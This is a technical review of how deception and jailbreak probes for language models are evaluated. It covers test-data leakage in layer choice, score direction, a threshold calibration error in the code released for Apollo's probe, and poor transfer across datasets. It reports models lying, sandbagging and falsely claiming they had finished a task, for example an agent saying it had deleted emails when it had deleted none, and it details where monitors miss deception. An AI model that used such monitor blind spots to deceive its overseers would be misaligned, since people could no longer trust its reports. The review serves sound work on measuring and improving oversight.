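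Several recent papers choose layers without using the test data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fixed the depths of their layers before seeing any results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer by cross-validation on the training data, and keeps matched pairs of examples together so that a probe is never trained on one half of a pair and scored on the other. In a test on a new dataset, choosing the layer with even a validation set from that dataset would use too much information about it. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) therefore picks the layer with the highest average validation AUROC on the source datasets, and uses no labels from the target.

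The layer that works best on the training distribution may work poorly on other data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, validation on held-out training data would have selected layers 4 and 5 for two of the deception probes. The researchers suspected that such early layers would disadvantage the probes, so they used a separate role-play dataset to select layers 22 and 36 instead. This is legitimate because the final tests used other data, but the choice of layers relied on a second labelled dataset that resembles the test data.

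### Measured effects

Few cases of selection on test data are confirmed, because outsiders usually learn of it only when a paper discloses it. In an early example, Azaria and Mitchell reported accuracies of 71% and 83% for the layer that did best on the test topics. Even fewer studies measure how much the selection raised the reported results.

*GateWatch* (2026), which monitors language models with small circuits of logic gates, has one of the clearest measurements of how much choosing settings on test data inflates accuracy. An earlier version of the analysis chose each method's main setting by its test accuracy. The later version chooses it on validation data and reports both results, averaged over 24 tasks. The strongest method fell 0.22 points, from 84.06% to 83.84%. A probe on sparse-autoencoder features fell 0.94 points, and the largest drop for any method was 1.40 points.

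The top five methods keep their order when selection moves from test to validation data, but the bottom three, which are close together, reverse theirs. *GateWatch* nevertheless describes the ordering as unchanged. The strongest method beat the second strongest, the sparse-autoencoder probe, on 17 of the 24 tasks when both were selected on test data, and on 21 when both were selected on validation data. The small losses in the averages do not show this larger change in the individual tasks.

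Rathmayr and colleagues found even less inflation on RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses. Choosing one weight on the test split raised AUROC by 0.0004, and choosing the best of 84 combinations on random halves of the split overstated the result by 0.002.

The largest measured effect comes from another field. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probes models of brain recordings in 36 combinations of model, starting weights and benchmark. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the output layer but did clearly worse when the layer was chosen on validation data. In 11 others, the advantage was real. Papers on language models often make the same claim about intermediate layers, but there are many intermediate layers and only one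 final layer, so the best intermediate layer will usually score higher even if all of them are equally good.

Selecting settings on the test data is most tempting when the best setting differs between datasets, as the best token did for Fomin. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained deception probes on pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other to be deceptive, and varied the wording. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the wording explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. They tried only three layers, so the layer might explain more of the variance in a full search.

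With the default wording, the probe's mean AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. A single wording chosen on separate validation examples raised it to 0.721. For the highest figure, 0.797, Natarajan and colleagues took 16 wordings, each aimed at one type of deception, and picked the best one for each dataset by its score on that same dataset. They openly call this an oracle result, meaning it uses information a real user would not have. Part of the gap between 0.721 and 0.797 may come from matching the probe to the type of deception, and part is luck from picking the highest of 16 scores.

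They also point out that on every dataset, at least one targeted probe beat the default, but this is weak evidence. If the default and the 16 targeted probes were all equally good, the default would have a 1 in 17 chance of coming first on a given dataset, and a (16/17)¹⁰, or about 55%, chance of coming first on none of the ten. A better check was to split each dataset in half and choose the probe on one half. That probe came first on the other half in 45% of cases, against 6% by chance, so much of the ranking reflects real differences between probes. The check gives only the chosen probe's rank on the second half, though, and its AUROC there would have measured the inflation directly.

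Choosing the best layer on test data can only make scores look better, so it doesn't undermine a finding that scores are low. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of probes for underspecified questions, chooses the best layer separately for each new domain and treats the results as upper bounds. Even so, transfer was often weak. The paper also uses a Hanley–McNeil bound to check that its weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, did not come from chance in a search of up to 49 layers. The result is about seven standard errors above chance, far more than such a search could produce. This shows that there is some signal, but 0.686 may still be inflated.

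### Which direction counts as a warning

A supervised probe learns from its training labels whether a high score indicates misbehavior, but training without labels leaves the direction of the score undetermined. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. It can separate true statements from false ones, but it doesn't determine which group is true. The paper states that it tries both assignments on the test set and reports the higher accuracy, so 30% would be reported as 70%.

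This rule adds little to the reported accuracy of a useless detector, which would average about 52% instead of 50% with 400 test examples. It matters more whether the direction stays the same on other data. If it does, a few labels are enough to find it. With a true accuracy of 70%, 11 labelled examples would be enough to identify the right direction 92% of the time. If the direction changes from one dataset to the next, no detector with a fixed direction can reach the reported scores.

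The random seed was less of a problem because the CCS experiments chose among ten runs by training loss, which needs no labels. Choosing by test accuracy could have inflated the results, since *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found that CCS does not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset. The same risk applies to detectors that compare a prompt with a randomly drawn set of reference examples, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends testing several draws.

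The best score direction for one of the probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* depends on the test. Its designers built the probe from the model's activations when answering "Yes" and "No" to a question about whether it was being deceptive, then reversed the expected direction because that worked better in their experiments. On Llama 3.3 70B, the reversed probe had an AUROC of 0.196 when false answers came from a role-played character and true ones from the ordinary assistant, and 0.655 when the same answers all followed the character's prompt. Reversing it again would raise the first score to 0.804 and lower the second to 0.345. Researchers who chose the direction separately for each test could report 0.804 and 0.655, but those scores would come from two different detectors.

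A baseline probe whose scores point in the wrong direction can also exaggerate an improvement. The largest gain Natarajan and colleagues reported was from 0.374 to 0.697, but the default probe would have scored 0.626 with its sign reversed.

The PARALLAX comparison, where reversing the score turns 0.27 into 0.73, is a stranger case because the activation-variance method is a supervised probe. Its direction was already set by the training labels, and only by using the test labels can one tell that the opposite direction would have done better. One possible cause is that the probe's input comes only from sampled completions, so it may be the same for both of TruthfulQA's ready-made answers to a question, even though their labels are opposite. If a random split puts one answer in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that has memorized the first will misclassify the second.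 Reversing the score would then make leakage look like detection. Keeping each pair on one side of the split would test this explanation.

### A jailbreak detector with a direction for each model

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci et al., 2026) describes a jailbreak detector that needs no training. It uses a technique called the logit lens, which takes the activation at each token of a prompt and applies the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activations into next-token probabilities. The detector then computes the entropy, or uncertainty, of these probabilities. Monotonicity, the best-scoring feature on two of the three models, is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in a chosen direction. If the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, monotonicity is 0.75 when the direction is down and 0.25 when it is up.

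Nikolenko and colleagues set the score direction to down for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and to up for Gemma-7B. They write that they estimated it on held-out data and then kept it fixed, but they do not identify the data. They tested the detector on six combinations of two harmless and three harmful datasets. The mean AUROC of monotonicity was 0.941 for Llama, 0.941 for Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma, and no result was below 0.70. For each model, any of the six combinations would therefore have given the same direction, so a lucky choice of direction can't explain these scores. But all six draw on the same two harmless datasets, so their agreement could come from a peculiarity of those datasets.

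The chosen score directions did not hold on a third harmless dataset, from JailbreakBench, which contains prompts on sensitive subjects, such as a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief. With these as the harmless examples, mean AUROC fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma. Against the harmful prompts of StrongREJECT, Llama's AUROC was 0.090, meaning that the harmless prompt was rated more suspicious in 91% of pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt.

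Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the two kinds of prompt. Overlap would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but an AUROC of 0.090 means that the feature still separates the datasets very well, in the opposite direction. The "natural" direction therefore seems to depend on the datasets compared as well as on the model. Prompt length or sentence form might explain the reversal, and Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with such simple baselines to future work.

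Nikolenko and colleagues also chose the layer using the results they report. They tested eight layers and report the one at about 69% of each model's depth because it did best on average. The choice hardly affects monotonicity on Llama, since six of the eight layers score between 0.926 and 0.947.

The appendix gives results for 24 features at all eight layers, and none of its AUROCs for Llama and Gemma is below 0.50. With one fixed direction per model, some of these 384 scores should be below 0.50. For Kendall's τ, another measure of trend, the AUROC at Gemma's last layer is 0.458 in the main text and 0.553 in the appendix. The appendix scores were probably computed by reversing every below-chance result before averaging over the six combinations, which would raise 0.458 to at least 0.542. The main scores at the reported layer are the same in both places, but the appendix overstates how well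 a detector with a fixed direction would do with the weaker features and layers.

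## Setting the alarm threshold: a deception probe reimplemented

After choosing the layer, the tokens and the score direction, a designer still has to set the alarm threshold. AUROC does not depend on it, so a paper can report correct AUROCs alongside a wrong threshold. This seems to have happened with the deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., Apollo Research, 2025).

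### The probe and its reported results

The training data consist of factual statements, each paired with two instructions. One instruction is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and in the other, the person is dishonest. After each instruction, the researchers fed Llama 3.3 70B the same statement as if the model had written it. They fitted a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received.

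They left out the last five tokens of each statement. The probe might be trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the words that make the statement true or false. Natarajan and colleagues explain that this is meant to make the probe respond to an intention to deceive rather than to the content of the statement. Later teams have interpreted this step differently. Natarajan and colleagues train on all the tokens before the last five, while Cooney and colleagues remove the last five words and train on the five tokens before them. The difference probably has little effect on ranking. When Natarajan and colleagues varied the design of probes on Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of tokens explained 0.3% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 5.8% for the choice of layer.

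To score a reply of T tokens, the probe reads the activation h_t of each token at layer 22 of the model's 80 layers and averages the results:

s_t = w·h_t + b

reply score = (s₁ + … + s_T)/T

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on replies much more complicated than the statements it was trained on. Llama concealed insider trading in some of these replies, and in others it played a deceptive character or sandbagged, meaning it deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

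According to Cooney and colleagues, the paper describes the choice of threshold behind those catch rates as highly unstable, because small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly change the share of deceptive replies caught. Natarajan and colleagues list other weaknesses of the original probe, including errors from combining token scores and alarms on completely honest replies.

### The step that differed in the released code

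The step that Cooney and colleagues had to copy from Apollo's released code to match the published catch rate, as they reported in June 2026, was the one that sets the threshold. The paper and the code differ as follows:

- Method in the paper: compute one average score for each harmless reply, then take the 99th percentile of those averages.
- Released code: put the scores of all tokens from all the harmless replies into one pool, then take the 99th percentile of the pool.

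The probe caught 96% of the deceptive replies in the role-play set with the pooled threshold and 73.2% with the threshold described in the paper.

Since the pooled step was needed to reproduce the published performance, the published figures very likely came from that code. The correction doesn't change the reply scores, so the catch rate can only have fallen because the threshold rose. The corrected threshold is set so that 1% of the harmless replies exceed it, so more than 1% must exceed the lower, pooled threshold. The 96% catch rate therefore came with a false positive rate above 1%, even on the replies used for calibration. Cooney and colleagues do not report how far above 1% it was, or how much the correction changes the results for insider trading and sandbagging.

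Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly. Cooney and colleagues thank Bilal Chughtai, one of the original authors, for discussions and feedback, but do not say whether they discussed the threshold with him. Chughtai and his co-authors in Smith and colleagues had earlier raised a different objection to such tests, about their use of role-play scenarios, which also applies to the scenarios in the Apollo paper. If the model is only playing a part, some of the replies that the corrected probe misses may not be attempts to deceive.

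*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also reproduced the probe, using layer 22 and 1,000 harmless replies. It reports an AUROC of 0.963 on the role-play set and a catch rate of 86.7% at 1% false alarms, and describes this as matching the original. But that catch rate is 9 points below what Cooney and colleagues obtained with the pooled threshold and 13 points above their result with the corrected one. So even if the reproduction used one of these two threshold rules, some other detail of the setup must also have changed the catch rate considerably.

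### How pooling tokens can lower the threshold

It is not obvious why the pooled threshold was too low. Averaging cancels out much of the variation between tokens, so if all replies were alike, their average scores would vary less than the token scores. The 99th percentile of the averages would then be lower than that of the token scores, and correcting the code would have raised the catch rate.

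The opposite can happen when a few short replies have high scores. Suppose the calibration set has 100 harmless replies. Of these, 97 are long, with 200 tokens each. In each long reply, 196 tokens score 0 and 4 score 2, so the average is 0.04. The other three replies have five tokens each. Every token scores 3 in the first, 4 in the second and 5 in the third, so these replies average 3, 4 and 5. The probe also has to detect four deceptive replies, with averages of 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 6.

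The top 1% of the pool's 19,415 tokens is about 194 tokens. The short replies supply only 15 of those, and the rest are tokens from long replies that score 2. The pooled threshold is therefore 2, and the three short replies hardly affect it. When each reply counts once, the short replies are the three highest scores out of 100. Only one reply may exceed the threshold, so the threshold has to be 4.

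| How the threshold is set | Threshold | Harmless replies flagged | Deceptive replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tokens | 2 | 3 of 100 | 4 of 4 |
| One score per reply | 4 | 1 of 100 | 2 of 4 |

Without the three short replies, the pooled threshold would still be 2, but the threshold based on reply averages would fall to 0.04. The correction would then make the probe more sensitive, as expected from the argument about averaging.

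The numbers in this example are invented, but something similar must have happened in the real calibration set, where more than 1% of replies had an average score above the level that only 1% of tokens exceeded. Short replies are a plausible cause, because some ordinary requests can be answered in a word or two. A few extreme token scores in longer replies could have the same effect. Cooney and colleagues do not identify the cause.

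Pooling weights each response by its length, so other researchers avoid it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how confident models are when they deceive, averages token values within each response before averaging over responses. Otherwise, one of its models would count for too much, because its responses are three to five times longer than the other models'.

### Good ranking with a poor catch rate

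The calibration error did not affect the published AUROCs, because AUROC depends only on the order of the reply scores. In the invented example, the four deceptive and 100 harmless replies form 400 pairs, and the deceptive reply scores higher in 394 of them. The AUROC is therefore 0.985 whether the probe catches all four deceptive replies or only two. For the same reason, recomputing the AUROCs from Apollo's released scores gives the published values, so it would not reveal the error.

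A high AUROC is compatible with a wide range of catch rates. If the scores of honest and deceptive replies follow bell curves of equal width, then

share caught = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and z is 2.33 for a false positive rate of 1%, 2.05 for 2% and 1.64 for 5%. The table compares this formula with measurements from a 2026 study of AI agents.

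| | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.90 | 30% | 40% | 57% |
| Formula | 0.96 | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Formula | 0.979 | 71% | 79% | 89% |
| Formula | 0.999 | 98% | 99% | over 99% |
| AgentDecept, false claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| AgentDecept, all deception | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Two probes with AUROCs close to 1 can miss very different shares of deceptive replies. By the formula, at a 1% false positive rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 misses 44% of them and one with an AUROC of 0.999 misses 2%.

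The role-play catch rates, 86.7% and the corrected 73.2%, are well above the 58% that the formula gives for the AUROC of 0.963 in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. One likely reason is that the two measures use different honest replies. The AUROC compares deceptive role-play with honest role-play, while the 1% false alarm rate is measured on replies to ordinary requests, which are probably easier to tell from deception. The probe may therefore flag more than 1% of honest replies in role-play.

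The measurements in the table's last two rows come from *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks with simulated email, shopping and other applications. The agents work under pressure, such as a notice that threatens their future use or a limit on how often they may query a service. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its queries and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each report by comparing it with the record of what the agent had seen and done. The resulting labels mark misleading reports, whether or not the agent intended to mislead.

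Zhang and colleagues then ran the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations at layer 27. Each transcript's score was its highest token score. On transcripts from Gemini, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive transcripts. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. Most of the deceptive transcripts therefore score between the 5% and 1% thresholds, where a small change in the threshold greatly changes how many the probe catches.

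With only 37 deceptive transcripts, the catch rates are imprecise. The 95% intervals are roughly 10% to 34% for the catch rate at 1%, and 41% to 71% for the catch rate at 2%. Even so, the catch rate at 1% is far below the 71% the formula gives.

Zhang and colleagues also set the false positive rate per neutral turn but count catches per transcript, and transcripts average 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of honest transcripts would raise at least one. The AUROC implies a much lower rate in this test. At the 1% threshold, 81% of deceptive transcripts score too low to raise an alarm, so every honest transcript that raises one scores higher than all of them. If a share x of honest transcripts raises an alarm, at least 0.81x of all pairs of one honest and one deceptive transcript are in the wrong order. An AUROC of 0.979 allows only 2.1% of pairs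 to be in the wrong order, so x is at most about 2.6%. The low catch rate is therefore a real weakness of the probe at strict thresholds, whether false alarms are counted per turn or per transcript.

### The cost when deception is rare

Suppose a company applies the probe to a million messages, of which 100 are deceptive. A 1% false positive rate gives 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 honest messages. The table shows the results for the published catch rate, the corrected catch rate, and the published catch rate with the 3% false positive rate from the invented example.

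| Catch rate and false positive rate | Lies caught | Lies missed | False alarms | Alarms per lie caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% and 1%, as published | 96 | 4 | 9,999 | 105 |
| 73.2% and 1%, corrected | 73 | 27 | 9,999 | 138 |
| 96% and 3%, hypothetical | 96 | 4 | 29,997 | 313 |

A company that relied on the published figures would expect to miss four lies. If it set the threshold as the paper describes, it would review as many false alarms as expected but miss about 27 lies. If it used the released code, it would still catch 96 lies but have more messages to review than planned. The company would probably notice the extra alarms, but it would have no easy way to notice the missed lies.

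With lies this rare, nearly all the alarms are false in all three cases. A team that can review only 1,000 messages needs a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and at that threshold the probe would catch fewer lies than at 1%.

### How well a threshold holds on new replies

Setting a threshold correctly doesn't guarantee the intended false positive rate on new replies, partly because the number of calibration examples is limited. With 1,000 harmless replies, the 1% threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score, so it depends on which few high-scoring replies the sample includes. In 95% of such samples, the true rate on similar replies will be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. By the bell-curve formula, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch 46% of deceptive replies at the lower rate and 64% at the higher one. Sampling error in the calibration set can produce much of the instability that Goldowsky-Dill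 and colleagues warned about. Setting a 0.1% threshold would require far more than 1,000 replies.

A larger calibration set does not help if the replies the probe scores in use are of a different kind. Natarajan and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, with a probe trained on Apollo's default instructions. They told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before its crashes. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. A calibration set of ordinary requests would contain few such cases.

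False alarm rates can also differ greatly between models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tests lie detectors on questions about subjects censored in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Its probe caught 85.7% of the untruthful replies from Qwen3-32B but also flagged 43.0% of the truthful ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 68.7% and 3.2%.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) measured how much a detector's false positive rate changed when the harmless tasks changed. The detector compares texts and uses no activations, but setting its threshold raises the same problem. The threshold produced no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol. If sampling error were the only source of uncertainty, a true rate above about 1.5% would be unlikely. On harmless replies to new kinds of request, with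 source material in new formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%). Raising the threshold to suit the calibration replies had also reduced the number of target cases caught on Luna from 11 of 19 to 1.

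## Deception probes on new datasets

The calibration error in Apollo's code changed how many lies the probe caught, but not how it ranked replies. But the ranking itself can fail on a new kind of deception. Apollo trained its probe on statements that followed an honest or a dishonest instruction, and the probe then ranked replies almost perfectly in tests of role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. So one direction in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B seemed to work for quite different kinds of deception. When researchers later trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on another, the results were much worse.

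### Three datasets and five small models

In August 2026 an independent researcher ran such a test on Apollo's three datasets. The researcher first recomputed nine published AUROCs from Apollo's released scores and got exactly the same values. The researcher then trained new probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, three from Llama and two from Gemma. Each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other two. The probes were logistic regressions on activations averaged over the whole reply, at the same relative depth as Apollo's layer 22 of 80.

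On new examples from the training dataset, mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Over the 30 tests on a different dataset, it was 0.468. In five of those tests, one per model, probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagging backwards, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 must then average about 0.52, hardly better than chance. Reversing the sign of the role-play probes would give 0.73 to 0.84 on sandbagging, but a user would need labeled sandbagging examples to know that the sign was wrong.

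These results do not contradict Apollo's. Apollo trained its probe on instruction pairs rather than on one of the three test datasets, and the probe's weights cannot be used on a smaller model. Llama 3.3 70B also wrote all the replies, so the small models were processing deceptive text from another model and may have lacked the knowledge that the larger model withheld. The small models' probes were also weaker from the start. Llama-3.1-8B's probe reached an AUROC of 0.9365 when trained and tested on role-play, narrowly missing the researcher's minimum of 0.94.

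The answer formats also differ. The role-play data consist of free-form dialogues, and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. Even the probe on the 1-billion-parameter model scored at least 0.99 on the sandbagging data, which suggests an easy shortcut. That shortcut may be the source of the question, since most of the deceptive answers respond to WMDP's questions about dangerous knowledge and most of the honest ones to MMLU, a general-knowledge test. On 912 of the examples, the source alone gives an AUROC of 0.946. Nobody has shown that the probes use this clue, but a probe that did could score almost perfectly without detecting sandbagging.

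### Reading the last four tokens instead

In September the same researcher tested whether averaging over the whole reply had made the probes too sensitive to format. The researcher replaced each sandbagging reply with a fixed sentence stating the chosen answer, and kept the original label. The test compared two probes on Llama-3.2-3B, both trained on role-play, one averaging activations over the whole reply and the other over the last four tokens. The researcher had settled on this comparison using other models before running it on this one.

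| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original reply | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same rewriting helped one probe and hurt the other. The two changes differed by 0.400, with a 95% interval of 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher later found that the code had split some training replies incorrectly, and correcting this changed the difference to 0.395.

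The choice of tokens therefore explains the reversal on the original replies, at least on this model, but not the failure to transfer, because 0.577 is still a poor score. The cause of the remaining differences is also unclear. The fixed sentence changes more than the format, because it also removes the reasoning on which a reply's label was based. In earlier trials, removing only the formatting tags had made little difference.

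Natarajan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in their probes' AUROC, and the choice of tokens explained hardly any. But they scored each probe on validation examples from three datasets combined, so a token rule that helped on one dataset and hurt on another could leave the score almost unchanged. The follow-up used a single pair of datasets. The 70.6% also depends on which wordings they tested, since a few very bad ones would raise it.

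### More kinds of lie on a larger model

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test lie detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, all written by the four models under test. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one of these models, Llama 3.3 70B, using five of the datasets plus a set of instruction pairs. They trained one probe on each of the six and tested it on all six. Mean AUROC was 0.983 on the probe's own dataset and 0.732 on the others. Probes scored below chance in six of the 30 transfers to a different dataset.

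An average of 0.732 is far better than 0.468, but the two experiments differ in model size, datasets, layer, and whether the probed model wrote the text, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. Still, the near-total failure on small models did not recur on the model that Apollo used.

Kretschmar and colleagues had also tested a probe trained on instruction pairs, much like Apollo's. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies, its balanced accuracy was near chance on most datasets. Its ranking was excellent on some datasets and badly reversed on others. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe by the same recipe at the model's middle layer:

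| Dataset | What the model lies about | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | its own traits | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| Instructed Deception | facts, when told to lie | 0.95 | 0.971 |
| Insider Trading | its reasons for a trade | 0.93 | 0.338 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | the answer to a dangerous question | 0.41 | 0.675 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | whether it knows such an answer | 0.12 | 0.936 |

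Changing the layer fixes the worst result but ruins a good one. A designer with only one of these datasets would confidently choose a layer that could be wrong for another. A poor choice of layer can explain any single failure in the table, but neither of these two layers works on all five datasets.

The repaired result is also less impressive than it looks. In the Knowledge Report data, 125 of the 139 lies are denials such as "I do not know the answer", compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flags every denial therefore catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 7% of the honest replies, for an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only identically worded replies, 78 lies and 112 honest denials, the layer-40 probe's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.779. That is still above 0.733, the 97.5th percentile for random directions, but the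 lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so the probe may be partly detecting topic. At the benchmark's threshold, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies.

### Training on lies the model wrote itself

Apollo's training statements were off-policy, meaning that the probed model did not write them. A model reading a prewritten statement after a dishonest instruction may be in a different internal state from one composing a lie. If so, better training text should improve transfer.

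*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2026) tested how training data affects probe generalization for eight model behaviors. Probes generalized worse when trained on text the model had not written, but a change of domain reduced performance more. Deception probes had the largest drop in AUROC of the eight when the domain changed.

Al Zami and colleagues got a similar benefit from on-policy text. They trained a probe on 3,285 of Llama's own replies, about half of them lies, from a UK AI Security Institute dataset. Its mean AUROC over the five benchmark datasets was 0.878, against 0.778 for the probe trained on instruction pairs. The new training set also has different prompts and different lies, so the gain may not come from using Llama's own replies. Although the new probe ranked replies better, balanced accuracy at the benchmark's threshold rose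 only from 0.626 to 0.630. On the replies with identical wording, the new probe scored 0.686, which was worse than the old one.

Hopkins and colleagues at Anthropic designed their study around the same hypothesis. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings that tempt a model to lie, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. These detectors are not probes, but their results are still relevant. Their AUROC fell from 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training to at most 0.75 on others, which rules out the simple account that on-policy lies are enough to produce a general detector.

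Detectors transferred between datasets that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on false denials of an ability involving ASCII characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly. In both cases, the model claims to be unable to do something. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Noisy labels can explain part of this pattern, but they don't easily explain why the detector transferred between the two kinds of claimed inability.

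### Shortcuts in honest and dishonest instructions

Tests on natural datasets can show that a probe fails, but rarely why, because the datasets differ in many ways. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* changes one thing at a time. Its main dataset has models answer questions as characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. In the simple version, every false answer follows the character's prompt and every true one follows the ordinary assistant's, so the prompt alone reveals the label. In the stricter version, both answers follow the character's prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of Apollo's instruction-pair probe fell from 0.862 on the simple version to 0.438 on the stricter one.

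Three more tests each reverse something that usually accompanies truth. In one, the true answer is less probable than the false one. In another, it contradicts a character's private belief, and in the third, it breaks an instruction. For example, a prompt in the third test might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, where the true answer is "(13)" and the false answer is "[11]". Apollo's probe scored 0.170 on this test, so it usually rated the true answer as more deceptive than the false one.

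The training data may explain this. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes the statements in Apollo's instruction pairs as true. A true statement obeys the instruction to be honest and disobeys the instruction to be dishonest, so the examples labeled deceptive are also the disobedient ones, and a probe could learn to detect disobedience instead of deception. Apollo left out the last five tokens of each statement, which should weaken this shortcut but may not remove it. The shortcut would also explain the false alarm on the Boeing spokesperson who told the truth against orders. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the large effect of instruction wording as evidence that probes detect an intent to deceive, but the variance figure is equally consistent with a probe that tracks obedience.

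The strongest evidence for the shortcut explanation is that a probe scored higher when its training data removed the shortcut. The researchers trained a linear probe on simple facts and added questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. They supplied both the right and wrong answers and labeled them by truth, so that obeying the prompt no longer correlated with answering truthfully. This probe scored 0.976 in the strict role-play test, compared with 0.885 for the most similar earlier probe, which lacked the added questions. The new probe's training data also included one more topic, so the added questions may not explain the whole difference. Its perfect scores on the three reversal tests are weaker evidence, because its training data were built to remove the shortcuts those tests check for. Other shortcuts probably remain, since one of the earlier probes on Gemma 4 31B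 scored almost perfectly on all three reversal tests but only 0.171 in the strict role-play test.

A probe can also transfer successfully by relying on a shortcut. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B to detect lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on another, such as science. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000. But the subjects shared one template for producing lies, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

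### When nobody tells the model to lie

Instructing a model to deceive is a convenient way to collect lies, but a deployed model usually deceives without being instructed to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Every system prompt stated a fact, and every user asked about it. The instructed prompts included an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The spontaneous prompts included only a motive, such as the heavy fines a factory would face if the model reported a guard failure. GPT-4.1 mini judged which spontaneous replies were deceptive.

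| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, reply tokens | Spontaneous, reply tokens | 0.981 |
| Spontaneous, reply tokens | Instructed, reply tokens | 0.999 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, reply tokens | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.604 |

Probes transfer in both directions between spontaneous and instructed deception, but better from spontaneous to instructed. Transfer in that direction is also more convincing evidence that a probe detects deception, because a probe trained on prompts with no instruction to lie cannot have learned to recognize one. It may still have learned something narrower than deception, such as whether a reply contradicts a fact stated in the prompt, which would work in both settings.

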